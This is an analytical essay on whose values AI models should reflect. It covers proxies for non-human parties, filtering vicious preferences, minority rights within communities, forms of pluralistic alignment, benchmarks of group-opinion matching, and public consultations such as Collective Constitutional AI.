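Baum uses "standing" to mean having one's ethical views included. He considers children, animals, ecosystems, rocks, future generations and AI systems as candidates. Many of these cannot answer a survey, so a proxy would have to say what they would want, and the designer would have to choose that proxy.

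If a river has no views, as most people think, its proxy has to speak for its interests, such as clean water and an unbroken flow, which a hydrologist could do. But if Watts is right that rivers think, the proxy should be someone who knows how to listen to that particular river. New Zealand avoided choosing between these approaches by giving the Whanganui River two representatives, one nominated by the tribes and one by the Crown.

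Ancestors are not on Baum's list. In one way they are easier to represent than future people, because they left songs, sayings and agreements that their descendants can consult. But a descendant who speaks for her ancestors also has her own views, and a designer who counts both may be counting her twice. Demographers estimate that well over 100 billion people have been born, and only about 8 billion are alive, so if each person had one vote, the dead could always outvote the living. Baum sees the same difficulty with future generations, bacteria and AI systems that can be copied. It makes more sense to give such parties standing through a guaranteed speaker, or through limits on what the living may do, than through votes.

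If future people have no proxy, the weight given to their interests depends on how much living people care about them, and Baum shows how uncertain measurements of that concern are. He cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses, in which the yearly discount rate ranged from −6 percent to infinity. At −6 percent, a loss in 50 years counts about 22 times as much as the same loss today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of this variation comes from what people were judging, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from how the studies measured the rate.

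A single score already distorts one person's absolute values, and combining the absolute values of several people is harder still. Baum imagines one person who thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. If both views have infinite strength, their sum is meaningless.

### Views that would harm other people

Baum also asks whether to exclude people with vicious values, such as Hitler and serial killers. Including them could corrupt the result. But someone would have to decide who counts as vicious, and past definitions of madness and unfitness look wrong today, so it seems safer to exclude certain demands than certain people.

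The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed filtering out external preferences, which are about what other people get, and keeping personal preferences, which are about what someone gets for herself. He argued that counting external preferences can violate equal respect. His filter would remove a racist's wish that others have less, but it might also remove the view that everyone owes duties to a river, because that view is not about what the annotator gets for herself.

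A narrower filter would exclude views that give other people a lower standing. The annotator who opposes the dam would leave other people worse off, perhaps much worse off, but she doesn't claim that they matter less than she does. Defenders of a caste doctrine do claim that some people matter less, and they cannot consistently invoke equal respect to gain the power to deny it to others. The filter does not settle every case, because both sides in a dispute about abortion may say they are defending somebody's equal standing.

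### A moral floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should align AI to what people aspire to rather than to their combined preferences. They doubt that representing more people's values would achieve this. Their evidence includes a UNICEF estimate that about 80 percent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and the fact that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex acts. A model that faithfully represented each local majority would have to accommodate the views behind such practices and laws.

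One proposal is to set a floor that no preference can override. The system's objective would be competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The system may not break a constraint to serve the objective, so it may not lie even when a lie would help the user. If no answer satisfies every constraint, it refuses. Above the floor, it adapts to local language and customs. It also adapts its advice on questions such as how much to rely on family in old age, where no external benchmark makes one side correct and neither side breaks the floor.

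A minimum standard like this could protect a small community, because the accuracy constraint would forbid the assistant from repeating a slander about that community even if most annotators believed it.

Kazeev and Phan say that benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice, and that no new institution is needed to set it. Developers would publish each version of the floor with their reasons, and affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge it. But a developer could still leave the floor unchanged after a community challenged it.

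Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence of the floor belongs to a particular tradition. They reply that each part of it is judged by something other than approval: accuracy by reality, competence by outcomes, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. This reply works well for vaccines but less well for the claim that a river is an ancestor, because they would test accuracy with calibration benchmarks and forecasting scores, and no forecast can settle that claim. By their criterion, the assistant should perhaps adapt to the user on this point. But they also treat the rejection of evolution as a failure of accuracy, and someone could easily write a test that marks descent from a river as false, in which case the people who write the tests would decide for everyone what may count as a relative.

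The floor also seems too low for its own purpose. Kazeev and Phan say that views on gender roles have no external benchmark, so by their test an assistant should adapt to local opinion on them. Where the law lets employers refuse to hire women, an assistant could help them do so and still be accurate, honest, competent and lawful. Kazeev and Phan clearly don't want this, since they object to models that reproduce a population's misogyny, and they allow for separate safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs. But the reason to refuse is that women have equal standing, and none of the floor's four parts includes that moral commitment. Somebody has to add and defend it, which again raises the question of whose values the system should follow.

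### Minorities within minorities

A minority group with a good claim against the majority may also mistreat some of its own members. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka distinguished external protections, which shield a group from decisions by the larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit the freedom of the group's own members. He argued that liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal and generally reject internal restrictions on members' basic liberties.

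A people that stops an assistant from giving its restricted stories to outsiders is seeking an external protection. If a council asks the developer to make the assistant refuse to tell young members how to challenge it, the council is seeking an internal restriction. Some measures do both, such as a ban on sharing the stories, which also binds a member who wants to publish her grandmother's version.

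In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Susan Moller Okin objected that this distinction misses much of the control of women. That control takes place at home, in decisions about who does the housework or which child gets an education, where there may be no formal rule to reject. She added that a group's spokespeople are often older men, and that women, especially younger women, should take part in negotiations over group rights.

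Kymlicka accepted Okin's point that informal control of women counts as an internal restriction. Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin was judging other women's religions and cultures from outside, by the standards of her own. Leti Volpp later pointed out that people tend to blame culture when a minority man mistreats a woman, but blame the man himself when he belongs to the majority. These criticisms are a good reason to distrust outsiders who speak for minority women, but they don't weaken Okin's practical advice to include the women themselves.

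Chandran Kukathas argues that groups may largely run their own affairs as long as members are free to leave. But members can lose a great deal by leaving. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025), a member who gives up membership has 30 days to leave her home on Pueblo land and can never rejoin. A formal right to leave offers little protection to someone who believes that her kin and land make her who she is.

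### *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*

Julia Martinez, a member of Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man in 1941. Two years earlier, the Pueblo had passed an ordinance that granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. The Martinez children grew up on the reservation, and the trial court found that Julia's daughter Audrey was "culturally, for all practical purposes", Santa Claran. But the children could not vote in tribal elections or inherit their mother's home, and they would have no right to stay on the reservation after her death.

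The mother and daughter tried to persuade the Pueblo to change the rule, then sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes to deny anyone the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge ruled for the Pueblo, reasoning that its people should decide which traditional values to keep because they have to live with the decision. The appeal court ruled for the Martinezes. It noted that the ordinance was recent and did a poor job of identifying who was culturally Santa Claran.

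The U.S. Supreme Court then ruled for the Pueblo without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that the Pueblo was immune from the suit, that the Act let federal courts intervene only when a tribe detained somebody, and that further intervention would undermine tribal self-government. Tribal forums could hear other complaints. Justice White dissented because the Pueblo's council had both legislative and judicial power, so he thought the Court had left the enforcement of people's rights to the body they were accusing.

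The Pueblo eventually changed the rule itself. *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that members voted overwhelmingly for a change, and the Pueblo repealed the ordinance on 18 December 2014. Children born since then can join through either parent if the council approves. People born earlier with only one member parent have to apply, and must state on the form how well they speak Tewa and whether they have ever disobeyed the council. If the old law excluded several generations in a row, an applicant may first have to seek membership for a dead parent or grandparent. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2026), which includes a November 2025 amendment, no longer labels this procedure "interim" in its heading, and it bars courts from reviewing the council's decision.

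Defenders of self-government can point out that the Pueblo reformed without a federal order, while critics can reply that the reform came 36 years after the judgment and that the people the ordinance excluded still depend on the council's discretion. Nobody knows how a ruling for the Martinezes would have affected the Pueblo.

A developer who consulted only enrolled members in 1978 would have left out Audrey Martinez, and one who asked only the council would probably have missed her mother's objection as well. Unlike the Court, a developer could have listened to Audrey without making her a member or overruling anybody. The developer can accept the council's word on who belongs and who speaks officially for the Pueblo, and still ask people affected by the council's rules what they think, recording their answers separately. However, outsiders may seek out the dissenters they already agree with,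 and in a community of 1,350 people a few details can identify a dissenter.

### When a missing concept is an injustice

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a society lacks a concept that someone needs to understand her experience or explain it to others, because people like her have had too little part in shaping the shared concepts. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, so when Wood applied for unemployment benefits she could cite only personal reasons, and her claim failed.

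Training data can put people in a similar position. Suppose schools punished the river's people for speaking their language, so that outsiders wrote nearly everything about them in the data. If an assistant can then state their idea of kinship with a river only as a feeling, and a user's submission fails as a result, the case fits Fricker's account well. It differs from Wood's case in that she had no name for what was happening to her, while the river's people understand their own idea but lack listeners who do. Kristie Dotson and Gaile Pohlhaus have described related wrongs in which a marginalised group has the concepts but dominant groups fail or refuse to use them.

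Other gaps in the data are not hermeneutical injustices. If a community kept a story out because outsiders should not hear it, the community still controls the story. If a concept is missing because it is new, that may be nobody's fault. If a chatbot has the concept but seldom uses it without a hint, as Haghighi and colleagues found, the problem is how the model ranks its answers. Many annotators may also understand what it means to call a river an ancestor and think the claim is false. That disagreement does not by itself wrong anyone. Calling every such rejection a hermeneutical injustice would imply that nobody can understand a minority view and still reject it.

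### More weight, a veto or neither

It makes sense to give extra weight to people who know more about the matter, such as the targets of a demeaning remark, or who will bear most of the burden. A group that loses every vote also has a fair case for more than its share of influence on the few questions that matter most to it. Neither argument justifies giving a group the same extra weight on every question. For example, the river's people have no special insight into how an assistant should explain tax law.

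A veto suits decisions about what already belongs to a people, such as its restricted stories, its membership and the right to speak in its name. Even a nine-to-one majority of outsiders should have no say in these decisions. The veto should not extend to help that members seek for themselves. Suppose a woman from the valley asks an assistant to write a submission on the dam, and her council says that only certain elders may speak for the river. The assistant could tell her about the rule, decline to write in the river's name and help her state her objections in her own name.

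Being rare or strongly felt is not enough to earn a view more weight or a veto, and a demand for power over other people does not justify either one. The ten annotators who chose B therefore have no claim, as a group, to more weight or a veto. The environmental lawyer among them has her vote and her arguments. An annotator from the river's people may also have a claim to be heard because of what she knows, and her people may have a veto over some uses of their knowledge.

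Graham would object to these limits because she holds that the law of the land is valid for everyone, not only for her own people. A developer who fully accepted that claim would have to build her account of land into an assistant for everyone, including people who think it is false.

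## Models that give more than one moral answer

A developer who does not want to impose Graham's account of land, or its denial, on everyone can try to build a model that gives more than one moral answer. Researchers call this pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) described three forms it could take, and later researchers have largely kept the paper's terms.

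### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, a term from political science for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for example on safety.

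In the river case, such a model would explain both answer A, which weighs jobs against the community's attachment, and answer B, which treats the river as a party. Whether B appears depends on the range of answers the developer accepts. One suggested method is to survey a population, group similar answers and keep those above a minimum level of support. At a threshold of 5 percent, the ten annotators out of 100 who gave B would be enough to include it. But a people of 5,000 in a country of 25 million would supply about 0.02 percent of the answers to a national survey, which is below any threshold a developer is likely to choose. A very low threshold would also admit crank views and falsely suggest that they are on a par with the rest. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each answer has, though this would label B as a fringe view in every response.

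The format also doesn't suit the request, because the user wanted a submission on a dam and got an overview of opinions about rivers.

A steerable model adopts a perspective when someone asks it to. Its answer should follow from the attribute they specify, such as a culture, a value or a school of philosophy. The user could explain that her people descend from the river and ask for a submission written on that basis. She would get a usable document, and nobody else's answers would change. But she has to know what to ask for, and the developer has to decide which perspectives to allow. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad attributes encourage stereotypes. A model asked to write "as an Indigenous person" has to invent a generic speaker because the request doesn't name a particular people.

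A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If that population is the 100 annotators, the model answers B in one conversation in ten, which has all the drawbacks of deciding duties by lottery. If it is the valley where 80 in 100 chose B, the model answers B in eight conversations in ten. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form mainly for simulating populations, for example to test a survey before running it. They acknowledge that it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

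The best form depends on the use. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) contrasts a chatbot that advises voters with a character in a video game. The adviser probably needs to cover a range of positions, while the character only needs to hold one convincingly.

### How developers build them

Prompting is the lightest method because it doesn't change the model. The developer or user adds a description to the request, such as the name of a group, a profile of a person or examples of how group members judged earlier answers.

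Developers can also train a reward model whose scores depend on the user. One design adds a personal score to a shared one:

score(answer, user) = shared score(answer) + personal score(answer, user)

The shared part comes from everyone's choices, and the personal part from a small number of the user's own. In the river case, the shared score puts A ahead by about 2.2 points. If a user's choices give B a personal lead of 3 points, B ends up about 0.8 points ahead, and the model predicts that she will pick it about 69 percent of the time.

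Keeping a complete model for every user or group would be very expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They leave the large model unchanged and train a small add-on whose numbers they add to the model's own. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of numbers, the add-on can be the product of a 4,096 by 8 grid and an 8 by 4,096 grid. Training then adjusts about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

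Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues published in 2024, combines a large general model with smaller models trained on text from particular communities. The large model summarises what the community models write to give a range of views, selects the community model that fits best to adopt one perspective, and combines all the community models' predictions to match a population. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that trains a single small model to give several views, without a separate model to summarise them.

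Combining predictions requires a weight for each community model, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that equal weights are less neutral than they look. If a developer splits one of ten community models into two and keeps the weights equal, that community's share rises from 10 to about 18 percent, even though no one's views have changed. Adjusting the weights also cannot include a community that has no model.

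### Varshney's decolonial proposal

These methods can all leave the developer in charge. Varshney (2024), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, wants communities to do the aligning themselves. He compares companies that offer closed models to colonial powers, because they decide what counts as right and wrong and give other people no real way to change it. His proposal has four requirements:

- The model is open enough for others to adapt it to their own community.
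- Values come from the communities that will use it, and nobody assumes that they are universal.
- People can express values in forms other than commandments, such as stories, dance or ritual.
- The method is cheap enough for those communities to use.

One proposal draws on the Hindu concept of *viśeṣa-dharma*, or right conduct for a particular person in a particular context. Communities would make LoRA add-ons from their own teachings and share them in an open library, where others could revise them. Another program, the orchestrator, would choose which add-ons to apply in each conversation.

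Jacaranda Health, an organisation working in East Africa, trained Meta's open Llama 2 model on 322 million tokens (pieces of words) of Swahili and then taught it to answer questions on health and farming. This shows that a local organisation can adapt an open model, but not that an add-on can give a model a moral outlook. Varshney says that researchers still don't know how to extract values from stories and metaphor, or how to test whether a model has learned values specific to one context.

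The river's people could benefit from this arrangement because they would decide what goes into their add-on. But whoever runs the orchestrator would decide which users get it. A woman who has left the valley might want her people's add-on, or she might resent having the orchestrator choose it for her.

Open models also let anyone make an add-on for a doctrine of caste or race. Varshney considers arguments for restricting models on these grounds paternalistic, and cites a view that open models add negligible risk. He was writing about models like Llama 3, so new evidence is needed on whether this holds for the much more capable open models of 2026.

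### Personal preferences and communal norms

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. Someone in the minority on formality, length and style gets a model that suits her badly on all three. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, where some people gain and nobody loses, because the majority can keep the answers it likes.

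As evidence, Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent for personalised models on the LaMP benchmark, whose tasks include writing a headline in a particular journalist's style and predicting how many stars a shopper will give a product. These tasks, like most of the examples in the argument, are matters of taste.

A critic could therefore object that personalisation treats communal norms as consumer tastes. One person can prefer short answers independently of anyone else, but a rule that members ask the elders before speaking about the river in public is a norm because members expect it of each other. Gârbacea wants users to be able to override or delete anything a system has learned about their preferences. That is clearly right for answer length, but it would let each member opt out of the rule about asking the elders.

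A change to a model that pleases every user can still make other people worse off. Suppose two neighbours send submissions about the dam to the same office, each drafted by an assistant that has learned its user's view of rivers. Both neighbours are satisfied, but the river's people have to live with the decision. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, use the term "indirect stakeholders" for people whom a system affects although they don't use it, such as patients whose doctor takes notes with a language model.

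Gârbacea partly answers this by proposing bounded personalisation. Systems could freely adapt their tone, format and level of detail, but would need safeguards on value-laden topics. Requirements for factual accuracy and preventing harm to third parties would be the same for everyone. This is sensible for most requests, but applying it to the river requires first deciding whether the river is a third party. Whether the river is anyone's ancestor could also be treated as either a value-laden topic or a question of factual accuracy.

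The objection is weaker when a member wants something her community's leaders do not, because enforcing their rule on her would be what Kymlicka calls an internal restriction. A community-maintained add-on suits a shared norm better than private profiles do, but it gives its maintainers power over other members.

### How well models match group opinion

Two studies from 2023 established the usual way of measuring this. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the answers of nine language models with those of 60 groups of Americans. The mismatch between models and groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. It persisted when the researchers asked a model to answer as a member of a given group. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models represented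 worst.

Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a language model's answers with those of people in different countries, using 2,556 questions from international surveys. The model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to take another country's perspective moved its answers towards that country's, but sometimes produced harmful stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

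Those models are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, January 2026) covers far more groups, with 12,149 test items from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit, and tests 17 models. It uses comments on a post as the possible answers, and upvotes to estimate which ones the community preferred. Each model received a summary of the community's values and style, which GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments. Items have four options on average, so guessing would find the preferred answer about 25 percent of the time.

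| Task | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Pick the answer the community prefers | 30 to 40 percent |
| Predict how support divides, scored on the most popular answer | 10 to 35 percent |
| Name the community from its preferences | 29 to 84 percent |

The models also did worse on communities with fewer subscribers, which is a bad sign for small peoples.

The high scores for naming communities are misleading because the models mostly identified a community by its topics and vocabulary, using very little information about its preferences. When Lin and Wei repeated the task without the preference data, leaving only the text of the posts and answers, GPT-4o kept 92 percent of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94 percent.

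DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest both at naming communities and at predicting their most popular answers. Yet it came first, by a wide margin, when three other language models judged how well each model could write in a community's voice. Its low scores may be due to the limit of 1,024 output tokens that Lin and Wei set for every model, since R1 writes long chains of reasoning and may have been cut off before it could answer. The results therefore don't establish that sounding like a community and understanding it are separate skills.

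Upvotes are a rough guide to moral outlook, since people also upvote jokes and early comments. Lin and Wei compare the models with each other but not with members of the communities, who might also find it hard to guess which comment got the most upvotes. The low scores are therefore better evidence that the task is hard than that the models misunderstand the communities. The models tested were also no longer among the strongest by autumn 2026.

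Other research measures how many viewpoints an answer covers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two such tests. In OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, people judge whether an answer represents a viewpoint. PluralEval extracts opinions from online discussions and uses a model to check which appear in an answer.

The OvertonBench study had 1,208 participants. An early version from 2025 reported average coverage between 0.35 and 0.41 for eight models, where 1 means covering every viewpoint. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that a coverage score always rises as an answer includes more views, even though adding one group's view can lower another group's approval and long answers are hard to read.

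Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 survey collected 70 works, of which 29 stated both a form of pluralism and a real population to compare with. Because some of these works tested several things, the survey counts 38 tests: 18 of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and 4 of Overton pluralism. None of the Overton tests covered the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. The survey doesn't combine the studies' scores, so it cannot show whether models are improving.

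A single score can hide the fact that a model leaves out a minority's answer. Total variation distance, a common measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. If 90 percent of people choose A and 10 percent choose B, a model that always gives A has a distance of only 0.1. If only 1 percent choose B, the distance is 0.01. The smaller a minority is, the less the distance increases when a model leaves it out completely.

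### What developers' rules say about moral disagreement

Early instructions made little allowance for moral disagreement. Varshney quotes one from Anthropic's 2022 work that told the judging model to choose the "more ethical and moral" response, as if people agreed on what that meant.

More recent rules are much more detailed. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral rather than loaded terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Claude should also be able to argue for a position in terms that its supporters would recognise and endorse, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Under the constitution's honesty rules, explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't count as asserting that teaching.

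OpenAI often revises its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, it told the assistant to describe significant views fairly and to acknowledge credible minority positions without implying that they have equal support. On moral questions, the assistant should usually give context, including different cultural perspectives, without taking a side, but it should say that clear violations of human rights are wrong.

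Both companies therefore ask for something close to Overton pluralism by default and allow considerable steering on request. Neither tells its model to give moral answers in proportion to their popularity. Under either company's rules, an assistant could write answer B for a user who had explained her outlook.

The default is harder to get right because the river case has no obviously neutral terms. Calling the river a "water resource" or an "ancestor" takes a side, and even calling it "a river that some people regard as an ancestor" reserves judgment in the way Watts objects to. The company also decides which views count as significant or credible, and a view held by a few thousand people may not qualify.

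### A borrowed voice and an unchanged default

A model that can voice a perspective on request may be repeating a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani's way of testing this is to check whether steering brings the model's answers closer to what a group really says, and not merely further from its default:

gain = distance(default answers, group's answers) − distance(steered answers, group's answers)

Suppose 80 percent of people in the valley prefer B. By default a model gives B 5 percent of the time, and when the user mentions the valley it gives B every time. The distance between the model's answers and the valley's preferences falls from 0.75 to 0.20, a gain of 0.55. The steering has worked by this measure, but the steered model never gives A, which a fifth of the valley prefers. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, to check whether steering produces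 differences that don't exist, and rephrasing the instruction, to check whether the result depends on a particular word.

A model can also give the same answers as people for different reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one area of organisational decision-making, models reached similar accuracy in their final decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's decision process. A model could likewise learn that people in the valley choose B but wrongly attribute the choice to love of scenery.

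Even perfect steering doesn't change a model's default answer. Someone who doesn't think of her belief as a "perspective" may never mention it, and will get the default answer. She also can't steer models that other people use. An official at the planning office may ask an assistant to summarise 200 submissions, including one she wrote with a model she could steer. If the official's assistant treats rivers as objects by default, it may summarise her statement that the river is owed a duty as "concerns about cultural attachment".

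Peter and Devlin distinguish between reification, which reduces a complex identity to a rigid stereotype, and erasure, which leaves a perspective out. Poor steering causes reification, and leaving the default unchanged causes erasure. Developers have to choose a default, but they could publish how it handles minority perspectives separately from how well the model represents them on request.

### When the preferences are for an atrocity

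Aligning a model with a group's preferences does not justify what the model does if those preferences are monstrous. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a satire written as a research paper, about a fictional company that sells a model for choosing which people to grind into food. After critics complain that one set of values cannot suit everybody, the company aligns the model with the wishes of 32 communities. Customers can choose a template such as "Dignity-First Mulching" or upload a sacred text.

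The best joke is a table showing, for each community, how far the model's rate of killing each group differs from the rate the community wants. The groups are the elderly, women, immigrants, disabled people, dissidents and people of "low social utility". The errors range from 0 to 0.04, and the company presents them as progress towards inclusion. People chosen to be killed have ten seconds to appeal. The company discards "outlier complaints" from its surveys and replaces them with answers generated by a language model.

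Real distributional tests use the same kind of measure, and the satire shows that a small error means only that the model does what the community wants, whatever that is. The people who die in the satire are part of the community too, but their objections count only as a minority share of its preferences.

Defenders of pluralistic alignment can answer this part of the criticism. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting a distributional model to reasonable answers, and a minimum moral standard would also rule out mass murder. Wu and Bodhwani separate describing what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. These replies work, but they rely on a moral judgment that does not come from the preference data.

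Such filters don't address the satire's other complaint. The company lets communities configure how the model selects people, but it doesn't want any of them to conclude that nobody should be selected. In an author's note, Hong and colleagues say they do not think all alignment work is evil. Their serious claim is that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if harmful systems can pass the resulting tests.

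A satire is not evidence of how often this happens, and most assistants do nothing comparable. But the pattern could occur on a smaller scale. A dam company might offer every village along the river a consultation assistant that speaks its dialect, respects its customs and helps residents choose between compensation packages. The assistant could accurately represent each village's preferences about compensation, and the company could cite this as evidence of respect without having asked the villages whether to build the dam.

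### A test that the people described could judge

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011 that people should try to state their opponents' views so well that the opponents cannot tell whether one of their own is speaking. Members of a community could judge a model's answers in a similar way, without knowing who or what wrote each one.

Suppose the river's people agree to take part. They choose 20 questions and exclude any subject that outsiders should not discuss. For each question, the developer collects one answer from a member, one from the model when asked to take the people's perspective, and one from an outsider who has read about the people. An editor makes the answers similar in length and style, so that polished prose doesn't reveal which one came from the model. Twenty other members then say which answers they would accept from a fellow member, and why.

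Members' answers are needed as a baseline because people often disagree with their neighbours. If judges accept 80 percent of members' answers, 75 percent of the model's and 40 percent of the outsiders', the model is doing well. If they accept only 40 percent of the model's, it probably sounds like the outsiders whose writing it learned from. Each kind of answer would receive 400 judgments, giving a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the judgments were independent. The true margin would be larger because each judge would make 20 of the 400.

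The judges' reasons matter as much as the percentages. A judge might accept an answer's conclusion but say that nobody from the valley would argue for it that way. Some questions should be ones that members would decline to answer, to test whether the model also declines. The developer should also include answers to a user who never mentions the valley, to test the default.

Using human judges would be slower and more expensive than using language models, as Lin and Wei did for their writing task. But a judge model that shares the writer's misconceptions cannot detect them. Finding twenty judges among a people of 5,000 is realistic if the developer pays them and lets them see the results.

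A good result would show that the model can state the people's views in a way they recognise. It would not address the objection Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander participants raised to an "AI Elder", which was about whom such a system would be accountable to. The river's people might also refuse to supply questions or judges. If they did, the developer would have no good grounds for claiming that its model represents them.

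## Consultation, consent and control over the data

If the river's people refuse to judge an assistant's answers, the developer loses some evidence but can carry on as before. The people can supply data, but they lack what Mushkani calls procedural standing, the ability to influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about the system. Varied outputs don't give them that standing, because an assistant could offer answers A and B in the right proportions while the developer alone decided what to ask, how to combine the votes and when to change the result.

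### What annotators' judgments are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to examine. In the evidence role, they tell the designers something new, either a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, because of who they are, their judgment helps decide what the system should do, even if a designer thinks they are wrong.

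Each role calls for different recruits and gives disagreement a different meaning. The last column applies the distinction to the river case.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement suggests | Why include the river's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misread the designers | No reason, unless the designers want to follow that people's views |
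| Evidence about a fact | People in a position to know | Someone is mistaken | They may foresee harms that outsiders miss |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of the community | The community is divided | The picture is wrong without them |
| Authority | A random or representative group | People with a right to decide want different things | The decision is unfair without them |

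Developers usually check annotators' work by measuring how often they agree with the designers' own labels or with each other. OpenAI's InstructGPT team used 75 percent agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off for applicants, a check that suits the extension role. But neither check makes sense when annotators are supposed to show how a community is divided, or to exercise authority. Two annotators drawn at random from the 100 in the river case agree about 82 percent of the time, and dismissing the ten who chose B would raise that figure to 100 percent.

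Coyne warns that a company can misstate the role its annotators play. If it says the public chose the assistant's values but keeps the power to screen, instruct and overrule its annotators, some of the blame for bad outputs appears to shift to the public. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different qualities. Designers could decide an assistant's tone themselves, ask a community what it finds offensive, and give a representative group authority over how the assistant handles political controversies. The river request involves several such qualities, including how well the submission reads, whether it describes the people's belief correctly, and whether an assistant should speak about the river at all. Coyne leaves open how to weigh the pipelines when they conflict.

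The best-known consultations have involved members of the general public. The authority role depends on representing the general population, so it would give a people of 5,000 very little say. A people's authority over its own stories rests instead on its history of self-government and doesn't require a random sample.

### Three consultations

For the STELA project, Bergman and colleagues at Google DeepMind held group discussions with people from four historically underrepresented groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and people of Southeast Asian descent. Participants discussed a language model's answers, and the researchers used their comments to develop rules for such models. In their 2024 paper, the researchers concluded that discussion can bring out norms that people hold but have not put into words. Group discussion fits the view that moral judgment belongs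 in conversation much better than rating answers alone does. However, the project did not train a model on the rules, and none of the four groups was an Indigenous people.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, trained a model. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't also match by race because they depended on the survey company's demographic categories. They screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI.

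Participants used Polis, an online discussion tool, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that this kind of training could not implement, leaving 275 statements. They ranked these by a measure of agreement across groups, kept enough to cover 95 distinct ideas and reworded them as 75 principles. They then trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's.

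About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model that used the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model in mathematics and language. So a public consultation can supply usable principles without making a model less capable.

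The results are less encouraging for people with a relational outlook. The researchers dropped a statement that put the common good above individual preferences, and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the opinion groups did not agree on them. The final list does include a principle about helping communities "flourish together". Anthropic's list had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public's list has none that mentions such people, though "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives" was one of the 21 statements the researchers supplied to start the discussion. Asking the public can therefore remove a protection that designers had included, even if this one was crude.

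The instructions told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Coyne thinks the method probably mixes authority with evidence, but Anthropic kept the power to decide what to do with the result. Participants still had real influence over a product, because Anthropic chose to add a principle about disability rights from this research to Claude's constitution, as its 2024 model card for Claude 3 reports.

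OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the company's Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their judgments in their own language. Each person ranked four answers to at least five prompts that OpenAI had selected. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They differed from it mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

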